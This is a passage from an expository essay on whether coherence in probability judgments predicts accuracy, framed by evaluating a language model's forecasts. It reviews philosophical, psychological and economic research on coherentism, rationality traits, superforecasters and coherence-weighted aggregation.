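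Elections and climate are causally connected, since a government can change emissions policy, but that connection constrains the model's answers only if someone asks about it. Suppose the planners also ask for the chance of damage above $1 billion if the party wins and if it loses, and the model answers 0.30 and 0.50. The overall chance must then be 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.39, which contradicts the model's earlier answer of 0.90. Questions that link two topics can expose contradictions that separate questions don't. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about the joint outcomes of two stocks, the average sure profit rose by 0.0024.

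Even so, the linking questions don't let us infer accuracy on climate from accuracy on elections. The figure of 0.39 depends on the model's two conditional estimates of climate damage, which are as unverified as the answer they contradict. If both estimates had been 0.90, the same election forecast would have supported the original answer.

Any inference from one domain to the other must therefore rest on evidence about how the systems that produce the answers tend to behave. Imagine 100 models, half of which are accurate about climate. If 40 of the 50 accurate models and 20 of the 50 inaccurate ones are coherent on elections, then a model that is coherent on elections has a 67% chance of being accurate about climate (40 out of 60). If 30 models in each half are coherent on elections, the chance stays at 50%, and the planners have learned nothing from the election test. Both sets of numbers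 are consistent with the laws of probability, and only data on real models can show which is nearer the truth.

### Whether agreement makes truth more likely

Philosophers have long debated the related question of whether beliefs or reports that fit together are more likely to be true for that reason. The question matters most to coherentists, who hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. Erik Olsson, a participant in the debate, warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* that "coherence" here means mutual support among claims, not obedience to the probability axioms. Laurence BonJour gives an example of three claims that lack such support: this chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged, and today is Thursday. A forecaster could still assign them probabilities that are coherent in the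 sense used so far.

Coherentists face an objection similar to the argument about coherent forecasts. For any coherent system of beliefs, one can conceive of an equally coherent system that is incompatible with it, so we can't tell from coherence alone which is true. Coherentists usually answer that people get their beliefs from sources such as perception, memory and testimony rather than picking them at random, and that agreement among these sources would be a strange coincidence if they were all wrong.

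BonJour made this case in 1985 with an example about witnesses. If several witnesses independently tell the same story, he argued, then sufficient agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no witness had any credibility to begin with. C. I. Lewis, who had introduced the example in 1946, thought that each witness needed at least a little credibility. Proofs by Michael Huemer and by Olsson later supported Lewis, given the standard definition of independence. Under that definition, one witness's report does not change the probability of another's once the facts are fixed.

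Bayes' theorem shows why. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% probability, and each witness has an 80% chance of affirming it if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Each independent affirmation then doubles the odds that the claim is true.

| Witnesses | One report | Two agreeing reports | Five agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each slightly credible | 18% | 31% | 78% |
| Slightly credible, but all copy the first | 18% | 18% | 18% |
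| Independent, but equally likely to affirm a truth or a falsehood | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Agreement can therefore amplify credibility that the witnesses already have, but cannot create it.

Later results cast doubt on even this more modest role for coherence. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, showed that no measure of coherence based on the probabilities of the claims can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and equally reliable. They compared two sets of three claims, each with a prior probability of 0.05 of being entirely true. A source's reliability is 0.9 if it is ten times as likely to report a claim when the claim is true as when it is false, and 0.5 if it is twice as likely.

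| | Prior probability that exactly one claim is false | Exactly two | All three | Probability that all are true after reports, reliability 0.9 | The same, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

With highly reliable sources, the main danger is a single false report, and the first set is more exposed to it. With less reliable sources, two false reports become a serious possibility, which lowers the second set's probability more. This reverses which set is more likely to be true. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, there is a level of reliability at which that set is less likely to be true. Olsson reached a similar conclusion from a simpler case, in which two witnesses make the same claim. He let the claim's prior probability vary and chose the probability that the witnesses are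 reliable.

Some philosophers reject the assumptions behind these proofs. Huemer came to doubt the standard definitions of independence and of a witness without credibility. He showed that BonJour's position is consistent under different definitions, though he did not show that it follows. Schupbach argues that coherence does favour truth if the comparison holds more fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry warns that holding enough fixed would make the link true by definition.

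Others accept the proofs and defend a weaker connection. In Staffan Angere's simulations, almost all the established coherence measures gave the higher score to the more probable set in most cases. Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, argues that coherence implies some increase in the probability of truth, but the increase may be small. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a new measure that they found tracked truth better than its rivals, and conclude that coherence is probably the best guide available when there is no direct evidence. This weaker claim matters to the planners, who could use an indicator that is right more often than not. But the simulations concern sets of claims and reports with stipulated properties, so they cannot show how often the indicator would be right for a language model.

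### When every witness is the same model

For a language model, individual credibility requires that the model be at least somewhat more likely to give each answer, taken alone, if it is true than if it is false. The planners want to find out, among other things, whether the model's estimates of climate damage in thirty years meet this condition. Coherence could make them more confident in estimates that already deserved some confidence, but they would need another reason for that initial confidence. The comparison between sets of reports also assumes that the sets are equally reliable. A model that is equally coherent on elections and on climate may be much less reliable on climate, and its coherence would then not justify trusting it equally on both.

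Independence is even harder to satisfy. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann describe a murder inquiry in which one source reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but that is weak evidence that they are true if the sources conferred beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest.

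Asking a model each question in a separate conversation prevents its answers from influencing one another, but they still come from the same training. Suppose a model has learned an estimate of sea-level rise that is much too low. Its answers about flooded homes, damaged roads and insurance losses may all follow from that figure and agree perfectly. Their agreement shows that the model applied the figure consistently, but the three answers together are no better evidence for the figure than one alone.

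The answers may still be partly independent. A model might estimate total damage from published totals and estimate the parts from separate information about tides, buildings and prices. If mistakes in one kind of information tend not to match mistakes in the other, agreement between the two estimates is some evidence for both. That evidence is weaker the more often the model's wrong answers agree. If its answers agree 90% of the time when they are right and 30% when they are wrong, agreement triples the odds that they are right. If wrong answers agree 80% of the time, agreement raises the odds by only an eighth. Researchers can measure these rates only on questions with known answers, and the rates may be different for climate damage than for elections.

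## Whether people are coherent across different kinds of problem

Coherence in one domain does not logically imply anything about another, so any connection must come from the reasoner. Since the 1990s, psychologists have looked for such a connection by giving the same people several kinds of problem, each testing a different rule of logic, probability or rational choice, and checking whether those who follow one rule also follow the others. If they do, coherence is a trait, and testing it on one kind of problem helps predict it on other kinds. If they don't, we could not safely infer that a person who is coherent about elections is also coherent about climate, let alone accurate.

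### When a score reflects a trait

One well-known problem describes a woman called Linda, who sounds like a typical feminist activist. Most people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This error, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, breaks the "and" rule, because two things cannot be more likely together than either is alone.

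A person may get the Linda problem right by luck, so a tester needs several problems of this kind that rank people in roughly the same order. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha. For k problems whose scores have an average correlation of r,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten problems with an average correlation of 0.2 have an alpha of 0.71, just above the 0.70 that many psychologists treat as satisfactory. A high alpha shows that people differ reliably on problems like Linda's. But to measure a general trait, the scores must also correlate with scores on other kinds of problem and stay similar over the years. They must also reflect something besides intelligence, since intelligent people do better on most mental tests.

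Unreliable tests make the correlation between two abilities look weaker than it is. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people aged 18 to 35 seven conjunction problems and a set of base-rate problems. In one base-rate problem, a person comes from a group of 4 men and 996 women but has a stereotypically male description. Answering that the person is probably a man neglects the base rate. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.49, but the tests' reliabilities (alpha) were only 0.69 and 0.46, so much of the variation in scores was due to chance.

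The standard correction, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the highest one that the two reliabilities allow:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Here the square root is 0.56, and 0.49 / 0.56 is 0.87. With perfect measurement, people's rankings on the two tests would be very similar. The correction magnifies sampling error along with the correlation, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to the maximum of 1, even if we treat the reliabilities as exact. It also assumes that chance errors on one test are unrelated to those on the other. The corrected correlation doesn't show what the tests have in common. Both give people a stereotype to judge by, so someone who distrusts stereotypes could do well on both without being coherent about probabilities in general.

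### Decision-making competence over eleven years

Some of the best evidence for a general trait comes from two sets of paper-and-pencil tasks. Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff developed a youth version, and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff published the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery in 2007. In the adult community sample, people who did well on one task tended to do well on the others. High scorers also reported fewer bad outcomes such as foreclosure, even among people of similar age, social status and cognitive ability.

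Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, followed 146 people who took the youth version of a decision-making competence test at 19 and the adult version at 30. The participants came from a long-running study of drug abuse that had recruited children of fathers with and without a substance use disorder. Overall scores at the two ages correlated at 0.50, or 0.33 after controlling for vocabulary and executive functioning. These correlations show considerable stability over eleven years, particularly since the two versions had different questions.

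The individual tasks were less stable, as the next table shows. Its last column applies Spearman's correction, using reliabilities from 416 people who took the youth version and 214 who took the adult one.

| Task | What a good score requires | Reliability at 19 | Reliability at 30 | Correlation over 11 years | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Making the same choice however the options are described | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
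| Sunk costs | Ignoring money already spent | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Decision rules | Picking the product that a stated rule selects | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Confidence | Average confidence equal to the percentage of correct answers | 0.76 | 0.80 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Risk perception | Probabilities that obey the rules | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Social norms | Knowing which misdeeds one's peers condone | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.47 |

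The corrected figures for framing and sunk costs are rough guesses because the youth version of the framing task had only five pairs of questions and the youth version of the sunk-cost task had only two questions. A person's score on the confidence task at 19 did not predict their score at 30, and low reliability can't explain this because the task was the most reliable one at both ages.

As *Accounting for Individual Differences in Decision-Making Competence* points out, batteries like this one mix tests of coherence with tests of accuracy. The framing task tests whether a person's answers agree with one another, but the decision-rule task has a correct answer and the social-norms task compares people's estimates with a survey of their peers. The risk-perception task most resembles the checks researchers run on language models. It asks for the probabilities of opposites, combined events,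 and events that include one another. Among 146 people, scores on it had almost no correlation over the eleven years (95% interval −0.09 to 0.23). The decision-rule task contributed much more to the stability of the overall score, whose correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.35 without it.

The tasks were also only weakly correlated with one another at each age, with an average correlation of 0.13 at 19 and 0.15 at 30. Parker and colleagues put the reliability of the overall score at 0.77 and 0.81 because their method counts a person's consistent performance on each task as reliable even if no other task shares it. Those figures are suitable for predicting how the same person would do on the same tasks again. Alpha calculated from the correlation between tasks is the appropriate measure for predicting performance on different tasks. Six tasks that correlate at 0.15 give an alpha of 0.51, and a person's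 average on them would correlate at only 0.28 with a seventh task of the same sort.

Parker and colleagues also used factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions that could explain many correlations, and found that a single dimension fitted the data well at both ages. A single dimension can fit well even when the correlations are weak, because it only has to explain whatever the tasks share, however little. Earlier analyses of the two batteries had produced more than one dimension, but the extra ones were hard to interpret.

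### Biases that do not go together

Other researchers have tested cognitive biases one by one and found little sign of a common trait. Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, tested 243 undergraduates for seven biases. Some of these biases are forms of incoherence. For example, people with outcome bias rate the same decision differently after learning how it turned out, and those with anchoring bias shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen.

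Teovanović and colleagues built longer tests than most earlier researchers had, and all but the hindsight bias test had reliabilities above 0.70. The correlations between biases were still below 0.20. Correcting for measurement error raises a correlation of 0.20 to 0.29 if both tests have reliabilities of 0.70, and by less if they are more reliable. In a post also titled *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, Teovanović (2016) concludes that measurement error did not play a major role in the low correlations. He adds that Keith Stanovich and Richard West, the psychologists who began this line of research, never claimed that rationality was a single dimension.

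In *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, Berthet (2021) tested eight biases in 157 French students. No correlation between biases exceeded 0.22, and two factors accounted for 22% of the variance, far less than the general factor explains in language models' benchmark scores. However, several of the tests were unreliable. The test for belief bias, the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, had an alpha of −0.15. Spearman's formula for correcting correlations for unreliability can't be used with that value, because it would require the square root of a negative number.

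Berthet later improved some of the tests and gave three of them, on framing, overconfidence and outcome bias, to 104 adults. Their reliabilities were now 0.74, 0.81 and 0.85, but the correlations among them were 0.06, −0.10 and 0.08. After correcting for unreliability, all three correlations are still within 0.13 of zero. With a sample this small, the study could have missed a true correlation of 0.2, but not one of 0.5.

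Many other studies have used only one question per bias, which makes them much harder to interpret. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, gave 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian students, one of two surveys. Both surveys had one question for each of the same 13 biases, and all the questions were about business management, but the wording differed between surveys. The alphas were 0.37 and 0.23. Aczel and colleagues then made three surveys from three published versions of each of seven tasks and gave them to another 527 people. The alphas were 0.08, 0.16 and about zero.

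The wording made a large difference to how people answered, with between 17% and 82% correct on the task about small samples, depending on the version. Factor analysis also grouped the biases differently in each survey. It put base-rate neglect with the conjunction fallacy in one, with sunk costs in another, and with sunk costs and the gambler's fallacy in the third. If versions of the same question aren't interchangeable, a low correlation between two biases is weak evidence that they are separate.

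### How much the correction settles

Unreliable measurement therefore explains some of the disagreement, but correcting for it does not reveal a strong general trait. Surveys with one question per bias cannot show whether such a trait exists. Longer tests can, at least for the biases they cover, and their corrected correlations are still low. These tests cover only some of the 41 heuristics and biases that *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* lists as having measures of individual differences.

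The correction also widens the differences between pairs of tests. Burgoyne and colleagues gave their 331 participants a third test, the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test whether a rule is true. If the rule is that every card with an A on one side has an even number on the other, they should turn over the A and the odd number, but many people choose the even number instead of the odd one.

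| Pair of tests | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction and stereotype base rates | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Conjunction and card selection | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Stereotype base rates and card selection | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The two tests about probability and stereotypes measure nearly the same thing, but the card task is only moderately related to them. The true relationship may be stronger, because people averaged less than one correct answer out of ten on the card task. When nearly everyone fails, there is little variation for another test to predict, and Spearman's formula may not fully correct for that.

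A fourth test asked people to work out probabilities from base rates and diagnostic information, such as the chance that a patient who tests positive has skin cancer. Unexpectedly, people who did better on the other three tests gave answers further from the correct ones. Burgoyne and colleagues note that Stanovich and West saw the same pattern in 1998, and suggest that the questions were confusing, partly because some did not give the false-positive rate. They left this test out of their later analyses, which makes the common factor they found easier to interpret but also makes the tests look more unified than they were.

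The remaining dispute is mostly about how to describe weak positive correlations. Parker and colleagues found that a score averaged over several tasks can be stable for a decade and predict events in people's lives. But the same correlations are too weak to predict much about how a person will do on a particular task.

### Whether the common part is intelligence

Even a weak common factor might simply reflect intelligence. According to *What intelligence tests miss*, published by the British Psychological Society, performance on single tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlates with intelligence at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, but framing, anchoring and several other biases are almost independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of the problem.

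Composite scores correlate more strongly with tests of cognitive ability than single tasks do. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.53 between Stanovich and West's 1998 composite of rational-thinking tasks and scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later assembled the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which has 20 subtests, and its total score correlated at 0.695 with a short test of cognitive ability. The adult competence battery correlated at 0.61 with Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns. Longer composites are more reliable, which probably explains part of the difference.

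Burgoyne and colleagues dealt with unreliability by estimating latent variables, which contain only what several tests share and so exclude the error specific to each. They measured general intelligence with ten tests, and rationality with the conjunction, stereotype and card tasks. The two latent variables correlated at 0.54, and a model in which they were identical fitted the data significantly worse. After removing what the rationality tasks shared with the intelligence tests, they found that the three tasks still had something in common. The tasks' loadings on this remaining factor (in effect, their correlations with it) were 0.73 for conjunction, 0.48 for stereotypes and 0.27 for cards.

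That leftover factor is the best evidence that rationality is more than intelligence, but it comes mainly from two similar tests. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that the rationality tests may correlate partly because they share a format and recommend repeating the study with more varied questions.

Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh reached the opposite conclusion from data on 1,570 Australian twins. Dolan (2025) reports in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* that rationality and intelligence scores loaded on a single factor, and that adding a separate factor for rationality did not explain the data any better. Bates measured rationality only with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few word problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents,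 but most people think of 10. The test requires arithmetic, so it unsurprisingly measures much the same thing as an intelligence test that includes numerical reasoning.

The Cognitive Reflection Test is also a poor substitute for a broader set of tasks. In the second study by Aczel and colleagues, its correlations with individual bias tasks ranged from −0.34 to 0.34 and sometimes changed sign with the wording. Bates's result is therefore strong evidence about that test but much weaker evidence about whether people who avoid one kind of contradiction also avoid others.

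Some findings fall between these two positions. Erceg, Galić and Bubić, in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, report some evidence for a weak rationality factor, which they explain mostly by skill with numbers and by actively open-minded thinking, roughly a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. Burgoyne and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Simon Jackson and colleagues in which three things could account for all the correlation among the reasoning tests: fluid intelligence, how much confidence people placed in evidence as they gathered it, and how much evidence they needed before answering.

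If these explanations are right, people who are coherent on several kinds of problem are drawing on general skills and habits rather than a separate trait of coherence. People would then fit the general-capability pattern better than the general-trait one. The 0.33 that Parker and colleagues found after controlling for cognitive ability is some evidence that something else contributes, but their controls were also imperfect measures of ability, so they removed only part of its influence.

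### The same rule in different markets

Psychologists' test batteries usually change both the rule and the subject matter from one task to the next. Economists can keep the rule the same, because the test of consistent choice under changing prices works for any goods. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2011), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave this test to a large panel of Dutch households, 1,182 according to a blog summary, *Who is rational?* (2011). Participants divided tokens between two accounts in 25 rounds, much as GPT-3.5 did with its points (Choi et al., 2011, appendix).

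Men were more consistent than women, and younger people more consistent than older ones. Among people with similar income, education and family structure, those who were one standard deviation more consistent had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. The figure changed little when Choi and colleagues also controlled for past income, risk tolerance and personality. Consistency in the token game is therefore related to something that matters outside the laboratory, perhaps the quality of people's financial decisions. But wealth depends on many things besides consistent choices, so this result does not show whether the consistent players were also consistent when they bought food or gave to charity.

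*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) tested this more directly. In one experiment, 302 consumers completed three budget tasks, about risk, sharing money with other people, and food. Their consistency scores were moderately correlated across the tasks, most strongly between risk and sharing. The study also compared real supermarket purchases by 822 consumers across meat, vegetables, fruit and snacks, and by 938 consumers across periods between 2018 and 2021. The correlations in consistency were generally low here, even though buying meat and buying vegetables seem much more alike than taking risks and sharing money.

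Noise may be part of the reason. Nitsch et al. (2022) studied how reliable such consistency scores are and called the picture "sobering". If two scores each had a reliability of 0.4, for example, an observed correlation of 0.2 would correspond to a true one of 0.5. Supermarket purchases also differ from the experiment in ways that correcting for noise doesn't address, since shoppers may have food left at home or be buying for other people.

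The laboratory results suggest that people's coherence depends more on the form of a problem than on its subject. When the same rule was tested on choices about risk and choices about food, people's coherence in the two was moderately correlated. Aczel and colleagues set all their questions in business management but varied the bias, and found hardly any consistency. This comparison is loose because the budget tasks had many rounds, while the bias surveys had one question per bias. The supermarket data also suggest the opposite. But if the same holds for language models, the planners would learn more from an election test if it used the same kinds of check they plan to run on climate questions.

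## Whether coherent people are also more accurate

Coherence might still predict who will be right, even if it carries over only weakly from one kind of problem to another. Psychologists have tested this by scoring the same people on both coherence and accuracy. Some studies took both scores from the same answers. For example, people gave the chance that a team would win and the chance that it would lose, and the researchers later checked who had won. In other studies, people solved probability problems and also made forecasts about unrelated events.

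The planners can learn whether coherence on elections is a sign of accuracy on climate only from studies that measure coherence and accuracy on unrelated questions. When both scores come from the same answers, they will be somewhat related, because people who contradict themselves must be wrong about something.

### Superforecasters

Mellers and colleagues used unrelated questions. They studied superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of participants in each year of a series of tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Thousands of people forecast world events in these tournaments, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Mellers and colleagues gave two online surveys to superforecasters, less accurate "regular" forecasters from the same tournaments, and undergraduates with no forecasting experience.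 The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186, respectively.

One task in the first survey was a game about an intercepted message from either a Red or a Blue team. The message used a particular cipher and a low radio frequency. Players could look up two of four facts: how often each team used that cipher, and how often each used that frequency. A useful pair covers the same feature for both teams, since Red's frequent use of a cipher is little evidence that Red sent the message if Blue uses it just as often. Picking at random would produce a useful pair a third of the time.

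Two medical problems checked whether people chose the more informative of two tests and turned down a test that could not change the treatment. The second survey had five problems that required Bayes' theorem. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman with a positive result therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer.

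| Task | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up a useful pair of facts | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Chose the more informative medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Turned down the useless medical test | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Solved the Bayesian problems (average of five) | 51% | 25% | 19% |

The differences between groups in the first row could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two groups of forecasters in the third. The superforecasters' lead on the Bayesian problems was much clearer and held on all five. But superforecasters who got a problem wrong were usually about as far off as others who did. They did better because more of them knew Bayes' theorem or thought to apply it.

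Mellers and colleagues also asked people to put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible" in statements about world events. Superforecasters gave narrower ranges and drew sharper distinctions between the phrases, though the event described influenced their answers as much as it did the others'. A composite of each person's results on all the tasks correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for unreliability raised these correlations to 0.73 and 0.84. The corrections are large because the composites' reliabilities were only about 0.4 and 0.5.

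These correlations probably overstate the connection between coherence and accuracy. The composite includes the phrase tasks, which correlated with the coherence tasks at only 0.08 to 0.25. Superforecasters made up half of the first survey's sample, and oversampling one extreme tends to raise a correlation. The comparison group also included the undergraduates, whose forecasting accuracy nobody had measured.

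The coherence tasks, like many in psychologists' test batteries, had correct answers, so the study shows that people who forecast politics well also tend to be good at probability problems. That is a little different from showing that each person's forecasts are consistent with one another.

### The Coherence Forecasting Scale

Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a questionnaire that tests how well people apply the rules of probability. These include the negation rule and the rule that an event is at least as likely to happen within two years as within one. The questionnaire is separate from the forecasts, so this study also measures coherence and accuracy on different questions.

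In three forecasting tournaments, people who scored higher on the scale also made more accurate forecasts. The scale explained more of the variation in accuracy than any other psychological or demographic measure that Ho and colleagues collected. In an earlier research poster by Ho and Budescu, scores on the scale correlated with forecasting error at −0.41 among 243 members of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Numeracy and cognitive reflection were less strongly correlated with error.

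A correlation of that size accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. When people retook the questionnaire after a week, their two scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.76, so measurement error weakens the observed correlation. If the scale's reliability is 0.7, the corrected correlation is about −0.49. By comparison, Raven's Matrices correlated with accuracy at 0.23 in the IARPA tournaments, although the forecasters and questions were different.

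Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, list coherence among the predictors of accuracy but report that past accuracy is consistently the best predictor. A coherence test is therefore most useful before any of a person's forecasts have resolved, when there is no past accuracy to measure.

Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, included the scale in a larger set of reasoning tests. They selected the most informative tests using data from 170 people, then checked the selection on more than 1,000 others. In the second group, scores on the selected tests were highly related to forecasting accuracy. The first group forecast economic, political and entertainment trends, so their accuracy did not depend on a single subject. But Merkle and colleagues reduced all the tests to one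 measure of proficiency, which makes it hard to isolate the contribution of coherence.

### Intelligence, effort and practice

Superforecasters differ from other people in many ways besides coherence. They score higher on intelligence tests, are more open-minded, attempt more questions and update their forecasts more often. About two thirds have postgraduate degrees. They also worked in elite teams, while the regular forecasters in Mellers and colleagues' surveys worked alone and received no training in probability. Any of these differences could improve both their forecasts and their answers to probability problems.

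Intelligence is an obvious candidate. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people and found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy.

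However, intelligence alone would produce only a weak correlation between coherence and accuracy. In a 2012 study of college students by Elise Weaver and Thomas Stewart, intelligence correlated with accuracy at 0.17 on average and with coherence at 0.28. If intelligence were the only link, coherence and accuracy would correlate at about 0.17 × 0.28, or 0.05. Better measures of intelligence would raise that figure, but probably not near 0.41.

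*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* provides more direct evidence. Its abstract reports that sensitivity to base rates and skill in Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. The full one-hour test explained 75% of the variance in accuracy, but it includes real forecasting questions as well as reasoning tasks. According to a newsletter post about the test, the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40% in an earlier version, and the test was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best.

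Effort and practice are harder to rule out. Someone who works carefully through a questionnaire may also read more before making a forecast, and controlling for intelligence would not remove that difference. The superforecasters had already practised forecasting when they took the surveys, so learning to forecast may have made them more coherent.

### Giving coherent people more weight

Coherence can also help researchers decide whose answers to trust when they combine the judgments of a crowd. They first adjust each person's answers to the nearest coherent set, then average the results, giving less weight to people whose answers needed a larger adjustment. One common formula is

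weight = e^(−b × d)

where d is the distance between the original and adjusted answers, and b controls how heavily incoherence counts. When b is zero, everyone has the same weight.

Suppose two people estimate the chances that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The first person answers 1, 0 and 1, which is coherent. The second answers 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, which is incoherent because the first two should add up to the third. The nearest coherent answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, at a distance of 0.17. With b set to 10, the second person's weight is 0.18, compared with 1 for the first. The next table shows the effect on the estimate for Armstrong, and the effect if the coherent person had instead been equally sure that it was Aldrin.

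| Probability given to Armstrong | Coherent person is right | Coherent person is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent person | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Incoherent person, after adjustment | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Simple average | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Weighted average | 0.94 | 0.09 |

Weighting therefore helps only if coherent people are right often enough. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, report improvements of up to 30% over a simple average. Their data included 58 students' answers on 60 general-knowledge topics. They measured coherence and accuracy on the same questions, so the improvement does not show that coherence in one domain predicts accuracy in another.

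Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed these data with both kinds of weight in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. When a person's weight on a topic came from their coherence on that topic, the average error fell by as much as 21.4%. When it came from their coherence on the other 59 topics, the gains were much smaller, and they almost disappeared in the experiment where students judged all the statements about a topic in a row.

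Students who saw the related statements together could keep their answers coherent without knowing any history. When the statements were far apart, students found this harder unless they knew the facts, because true answers are automatically consistent. Collins and colleagues call this the diagnostic route from coherence to accuracy, in which coherence helps identify the people who know the answer. This route gives little reason to expect coherence on one topic to predict accuracy on another, since a person who knows about the moon landing may know nothing about the next topic.

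They contrast it with a causal route, in which people need the rules of probability to reach the right answer. Their example comes from four experiments in which 2,858 people learned some facts about two species of turtle on a fictional island and had to work out other probabilities with Bayes' theorem. Weighting people's answers by how coherent those same answers were reduced error by up to 38.0%. Weights based on the coherence of a separate set of answers also reduced error in most cases, but by less. Those separate answers concerned the same turtles and required the same theorem, so this was transfer between similar calculations rather than between subjects.

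Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019) also tested whether coherence weights transfer to unrelated questions, in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*. Participants forecast real events and estimated probabilities for events with known distributions. Weighting improved accuracy more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. Together with Collins and colleagues' results, this suggests that much of the benefit of coherence weighting is specific to the questions used to set the weights.

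Giving coherent people's answers more weight sometimes does not help, even when coherence and accuracy are measured on the same questions. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a fictional case and asked for the chances that a man belonged to each of four tribes. Each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.54 in one group and 1.77 in the other. Making each analyst's answers coherent reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, and averaging all the analysts' answers reduced it to 0.09. Giving coherent analysts more weight produced slightly worse results than a simple average.

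The same correction reduced the error of randomly generated answers by 36%, from 0.33 to 0.21, about the same as the analysts' 35%. Random answers reflect no knowledge, so the correction improved them only because they added up to too much. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the correction may already have captured most of what coherence could contribute, since the case materials contained all the necessary information and the analysts had all been told the same things.

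### Evidence that coherence matters little

Many earlier studies, including several by George Wright and Peter Ayton in the 1980s, found only a weak connection between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues object that Wright's experiments were too small to detect moderate correlations and scored the two qualities differently. Errors in opposite directions accumulated in the accuracy score but cancelled out in the coherence score, so someone whose probabilities summed to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on another could appear coherent. Mellers and colleagues add that most studies did not include people with widely different levels of skill, which would make any connection harder to see.

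Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, argue more broadly against using coherence as a general standard of rationality. They looked for evidence that incoherence harms people. In theory, a trader could exploit someone with circular preferences by charging for one swap after another, but none of the 107 articles they found documented a real case. Another search produced 1,036 articles, mostly about preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on another. Only four tested whether these reversals cost people money, and in all four the reversals or their costs fell substantially once someone began to exploit them.

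Arkes and colleagues also point out that a sensible rule can produce incoherent choices. For example, a polite dinner guest may leave the last apple in the basket but take one if there are two. This violates a standard axiom of consistent choice, which doesn't account for manners. In an experiment with more than 800 people, those who violated consistency over time and expected utility theory earned more on average than those who did not.

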